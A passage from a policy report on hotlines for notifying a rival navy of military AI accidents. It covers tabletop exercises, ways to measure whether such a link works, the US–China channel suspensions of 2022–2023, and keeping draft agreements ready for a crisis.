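The institutes test commercial models, so their work suits software agents better than boats. They could agree on one specification for the imitation networks that show whether an agent stops where it should. Each institute could then test its own country's agents and share only the number of runs and how many times the agent stopped. If an American agent had stopped in 970 of 1,000 runs and later turned up on a Chinese server, Chinese engineers would already know that it had failed to stop in about 3% of tests. They would still have to trust the American count, unless they could run the test themselves on a model that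 anyone can download.

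## Testing the link and keeping it alive when relations worsen

Government institutes test AI models, but no two rival governments are publicly known to have tested whether news of a military AI accident would get from one navy to the other's ships in time. The nearest substitutes are tabletop exercises, in which people play out an invented crisis. Two of these exercises are relevant to the link.

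### Buying a system, then explaining its failure

Afina also describes an exercise that UNIDIR ran at the 2025 regional consultations. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems for use against an adversary. For each purchase, every participant then voted for three of ten safeguards.

| Purchase | Safeguards that drew the most votes |
|---|---|
| Equipment that disrupts the adversary's radio, infrared and radar signals | Access to training data and test records; the buyer's own control of maintenance; a supplier's duty to keep the system reliable |
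| A swarm of uncrewed craft that tracks the adversary's smuggling | The duty of reliability; regular performance reviews; access to training data and test records |
| Software that advises commanders, including on the use of force | Regular legal reviews; access to training data and test records; the duty of reliability |

The votes are mildly discouraging for a link. Digital forensics, which reconstructs what a system did, was not among the leading safeguards in any of the three regions. Independent third-party review drew few votes in every region, and participants worried about confidentiality. The voting format exaggerates this a little, since a participant with three votes who cares equally about four safeguards has to drop one. Afina also warns that the votes show the priorities people expressed at the meetings, which may not be their regions' positions.

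In the second half, the participants' system caused unintended harm while working as designed, and then a malfunction caused more. They said they would suspend the system at once, send in a forensic unit, check the supplier's contract, and talk to neighbouring states and allies. They found it hard to settle who should lead a joint investigation. These are sensible answers, but nobody had to write a notice under time pressure. The consultation for Europe and North America, which the United States attended, ran out of time and skipped this half.

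### A carrier group in the South China Sea

The exercise that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution at Stanford University came closer to the swarm's situation. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that Shugart designed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme. In the scenario, set six years in the future, the United States sent a carrier group to help the Philippines against Chinese incursions in disputed waters, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. The players considered rules for these craft that ranged from a statement by Washington alone to a long agreement with Beijing.

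They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China rejected or broke them. Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons: American engineers would probably program their craft to follow such rules anyway, a public declaration puts some pressure on Beijing, and at least the American boats would not add to the confusion. This reasoning also supports a navy that wants to start reporting accidents before its rival agrees to do the same.

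Shugart writes that such rules may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, but that uncrewed craft could themselves have a calming effect. A government can shoot down a drone to show resolve without killing anyone, and its rival can let the loss pass. Something like this happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were disproportionate. But this option weakens the link, because a government that values it has a reason to keep its accident notices vague, and its rival has a reason to doubt them.

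How far to trust these results depends on who was playing. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes what appears to be the same workshop in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The participants came from AI companies, governments, armed forces and universities. They knew the subject well, but none of them had a ship or a career at risk, and an expert in Washington who plays a Chinese admiral can only act as people in Washington expect such an admiral to act.

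One scenario is also weak evidence of how often something would happen. *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on eight exercises about nuclear crises with two scenarios, and claims only a better understanding of how people decide. That caution is right, because even a link that worked in eight out of eight independent exercises could still fail 31 per cent of the time. A link with that failure rate would have a 5 per cent chance of eight successes in a row (0.69 to the power of 8).

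Exercises are better at revealing reactions that designers did not expect. Afina's participants feared that people in a hurry would rely too heavily on AI. In the exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), which dealt with AI in nuclear command, players trusted human sources of advice more than machines. Both could be true, since a player with time to think may doubt a tool that a tired operator would rely on. A simple precaution is to put the duty officer's name on every notice, so that recipients do not mistake it for the output of a program.

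### Measures a reviewer could apply

Testing the link requires unannounced live drills, in which the regular duty officers send the actual form over the operational line. Drills can cause false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. The two desks should therefore use a separate secret key for drills, so that a drill message can never pass the check for a genuine one.

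The first measure is time to first notice. The clock should start at the collision, because the swarm's operator did not know that anything was wrong, and stop when the rival's commander at sea has the message. Suppose ten drills take 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 25, 26, 27, 28 and 66 minutes. The average is 29 minutes, just inside the thirty that the commander allows himself, but in one drill the notice comes too late and his destroyers sail. Reviewers should therefore measure the percentage of notices that arrive in time and ignore the average. This percentage is also easier to disclose, because a navy will not want to tell its rival exactly how quickly orders reach its ships but might agree to report whether each notice arrived within thirty minutes.

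The second measure is the share of test calls answered. Operators on the Washington–Moscow link send a test message every hour, or 8,760 a year. A new link could begin with one call a week. If the rival's desk answers all 52 in the first year, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that it answers at least 94 per cent of calls, assuming the calls are independent.

Missed calls and dangerous incidents are not independent when a government stops answering for political reasons. A desk that answers every call for fifty weeks and none in the two weeks after a quarrel is available 96 per cent of the time. But if a dangerous incident is ten times as likely in a bad week as in a good one, the desk is available for only 71 per cent of incidents (50 out of 70). Reviewers should therefore report the bad weeks separately, and the two governments should agree in advance which events make a week bad,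 such as new sanctions or a large arms sale to Taiwan.

The third measure is the share of notices that the receiver understands correctly. After each drill, the receiving officer would answer five written questions before speaking to the sender: what happened, whether it is over, how many craft are out of control, whether the sender claims to know the cause, and what the sender wants. Reviewers should score each question separately, because a high overall score can include repeated mistakes on one question. For example, if 92 of the 100 answers from twenty drills are right but all eight mistakes concern the cause, the officer took "we do not yet know" for a denial or a confession in eight of the twenty notices.

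None of the three shows whether the rival would believe the notice. A drill can't measure that, because everyone knows it is a drill.

### Lines that went dead

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing published a list of contacts it was ending. The three military contacts on the list were talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy, and the maritime safety meetings. The list did not mention the defence telephone link, but Chinese officers did not return American calls, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post article, describes the hotline as suspended.

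The next test came in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. On 3 February Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina the next day, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

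The balloon incident is the closest the two countries have come to the case of the twelve boats. An uncrewed craft crossed a line, its owner called it an accident, and the other side did not believe it. The government claiming an accident refused the call, though it might be expected to want one most. Beijing had already given its explanation in public, and a call would probably have brought Wei a reprimand. An owner's notice is most useful before the other side acts, but the request for this call came afterwards.

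Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, 467 days after Beijing's list. UA.News reports that the two sides have made limited use of the restored channel since then. In October 2025 their defence ministers again agreed to set up military channels, which suggests that the first agreement had settled little. In August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theatre Command in Canada.

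Other rivals have had better luck.

| Link | Who runs it | Mandate | When relations were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow link | Leaders' staffs | Any subject | Has kept working since 1963 |
| US–Russian notices of missile launches | Duty officers | One kind of event | Russia stopped its New START notices in 2023 but kept these |
| Indian and Pakistani military operations hotline | Senior army officers | Fighting between the two armies | The officers used it to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025 |
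| US–China defence telephone link | Ministers and senior officials | Any military subject | Beijing declined calls in 2022 and 2023 |
| US–China maritime safety meetings | Officers of the armed services | Encounters at sea and in the air | China suspended them from 2022 to 2024 |

Some links run by leaders have survived and others have failed, and the same is true of links run by officers and of links with broad or narrow mandates. Bad relations don't explain which links survive either. Austin spoke to the Russian defence minister by telephone on 15 March 2023, during the war in Ukraine and the day after a Russian fighter brought down the Reaper over the Black Sea.

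Both failures in the table involve China, which fits Shugart's argument in the CNAS report that Beijing treats military contact as a reward. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of China's attitude from that of the links' design, but design probably matters too. Telephone calls and meetings require both sides to take part. A state can send a launch notice without the other side's cooperation, and it has a selfish reason to keep doing so, because it does not want its test mistaken for an attack.

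An accident notice can work the same way. The agreement should let either government suspend meetings but require both to keep sending notices and staffing the receiving desk. If nobody answers, the duty officer should send the same text to the rival's embassy and have it read out on the radio frequency that ships use to call one another. The link should also not depend on other agreements. CNAS notes that India and China had several accords to keep their border calm, and that breaches of one part weakened respect for the rest. Even so, when their soldiers clashed in 2020 they fought with fists and clubs, perhaps because the accords had kept them from using firearms.

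### Whether trust has to come first

In her reply to Sisson, Xiao held that trust has to come first. Less than four months later, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) made the strongest Chinese case for going ahead without it. She called it unrealistic to expect strategic trust over AI under current conditions and proposed limited technical cooperation on subjects with low political sensitivity, including exchanges about AI failures and accidents, crisis channels, and risk notices through multilateral bodies. The purpose would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". She admits that this goes against the usual Chinese view that trust is a condition for cooperation.

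The two articles agree more than their slogans suggest, since the first already recommended exchanges in less sensitive areas and official channels that stay open in a crisis. But they differ on whether a designer should begin now.

Rivals have reached agreements while relations were bad, which is evidence against the view that trust must come first. Washington and Moscow agreed on their direct link in June 1963, eight months after they nearly went to war over Cuba. In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on the sentence about nuclear weapons while Washington was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The suspensions of 2022 are better evidence for the trust-first view, because they show how easily an agreement collapses without goodwill. The view is also difficult to disprove, since its defenders can always say that two governments that reached an agreement must have trusted each other a little.

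Limited technical cooperation has a better record, thanks mostly to the missile launch notices. But Beijing's response in August 2022 is a problem for Xiao's proposal. Beijing ended cooperation on illegal drugs and talks on climate change the same afternoon it ended the commanders' talks and other military contacts. Both were technical subjects of global concern, roughly the sort she recommends. Their low political sensitivity did not protect them, and may even have made them easier to cut.

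Kahl's "no-regrets" steps are worth taking whatever the other side does later. He suggests that neither government use AI to simulate the other's official communications, and that the two agree on ways to verify texts and voices. Both proposals easily qualify, since verifying callers helps a crisis desk even if the rival never calls again. Other steps could leave a government worse off. CNAS warns that negotiating can itself reduce trust, and that in a crisis a government may treat a broken rule as a reason to escalate. A link that goes silent could be worse than no link if a commander who expected a notice interprets the silence as an answer.

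Past experience favours starting before the two sides trust each other, but only with steps that keep some value if the other side withdraws. Sending notices is one such step. Sealed logs and a second position source on the operator's screen also keep their value, because they help a navy understand its own accidents. Joint meetings, shared investigations and exchanges of test results are useful, but they lose nearly all their value once one side stops taking part, so the notices shouldn't depend on them.

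### Agreements to keep in a drawer

Some measures need both governments, and for those it may be best to prepare the text and wait. Shugart told Breaking Defense that negotiators could at least "set aside some concrete proposals for a better time". In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules for AI are close to impossible at present, but that a serious crisis could briefly make them possible. They say governments should have agreements ready to take "off the shelf", because drafting that starts only once the crisis begins will be too slow.

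The paper sets three conditions. The core of the text must be fixed in advance, including its scope, main duties and language, and a general plan for how governments will deal with breaches. The rest must be modular, so that negotiators can fit it to the crisis that occurs. The agreement should rely on existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones.

For the swarm, a draft could set out the duty to report a collision, the form of the notice, and the rule that notices continue when meetings stop. It would leave the minimum distance and the classes of craft blank. The two states would review it at their existing maritime meetings, without a new institution.

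The paper's model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft on a group of cooling gases was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016, which shows that a prepared text can save time. But political support for the deal grew through years of ordinary diplomacy, not in response to a disaster, and within a treaty system that had worked since the 1980s. The case is therefore better evidence for patient diplomacy than for relying on crises.

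Wilkinson and colleagues stress that not every crisis leads to lasting rules. They compare the 2008 financial crash, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and find that such rules are most likely when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, technical experts have recognised authority, and suitable institutions already exist. The pandemic did not meet most of these conditions. Governments argued about where the virus came from and who was to blame, and created few lasting rules or institutions.

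A military accident between two rivals resembles the pandemic more than the crash. One side's swarm hurts the other, and for days nobody knows why. The fatal collision near Hainan in 2001 followed the same pattern. China held the American crew for eleven days, each government blamed the other, and the first rules for such encounters took another thirteen years. The Cuban missile crisis was different because the same danger frightened both leaders. By this reasoning, a close call that alarms both governments would help an agreement more than a ramming that injures two sailors on one side.

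Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and admit that a ready text does not guarantee the will to use it. Two more objections apply to military AI. A government that expects a crisis to make agreement easier may put off steps it could take today. And a draft written in 2026 that sets distances for boats travelling at 30 knots may be useless for the vessels in use in 2031.

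Regular exercises could deal with the second problem. If officers from both countries tested the draft's rules in a yearly exercise, using that year's boats, they would find the clauses that no longer worked and could mark them for revision. When relations were too poor for a joint exercise, each navy could run its own with the same text.
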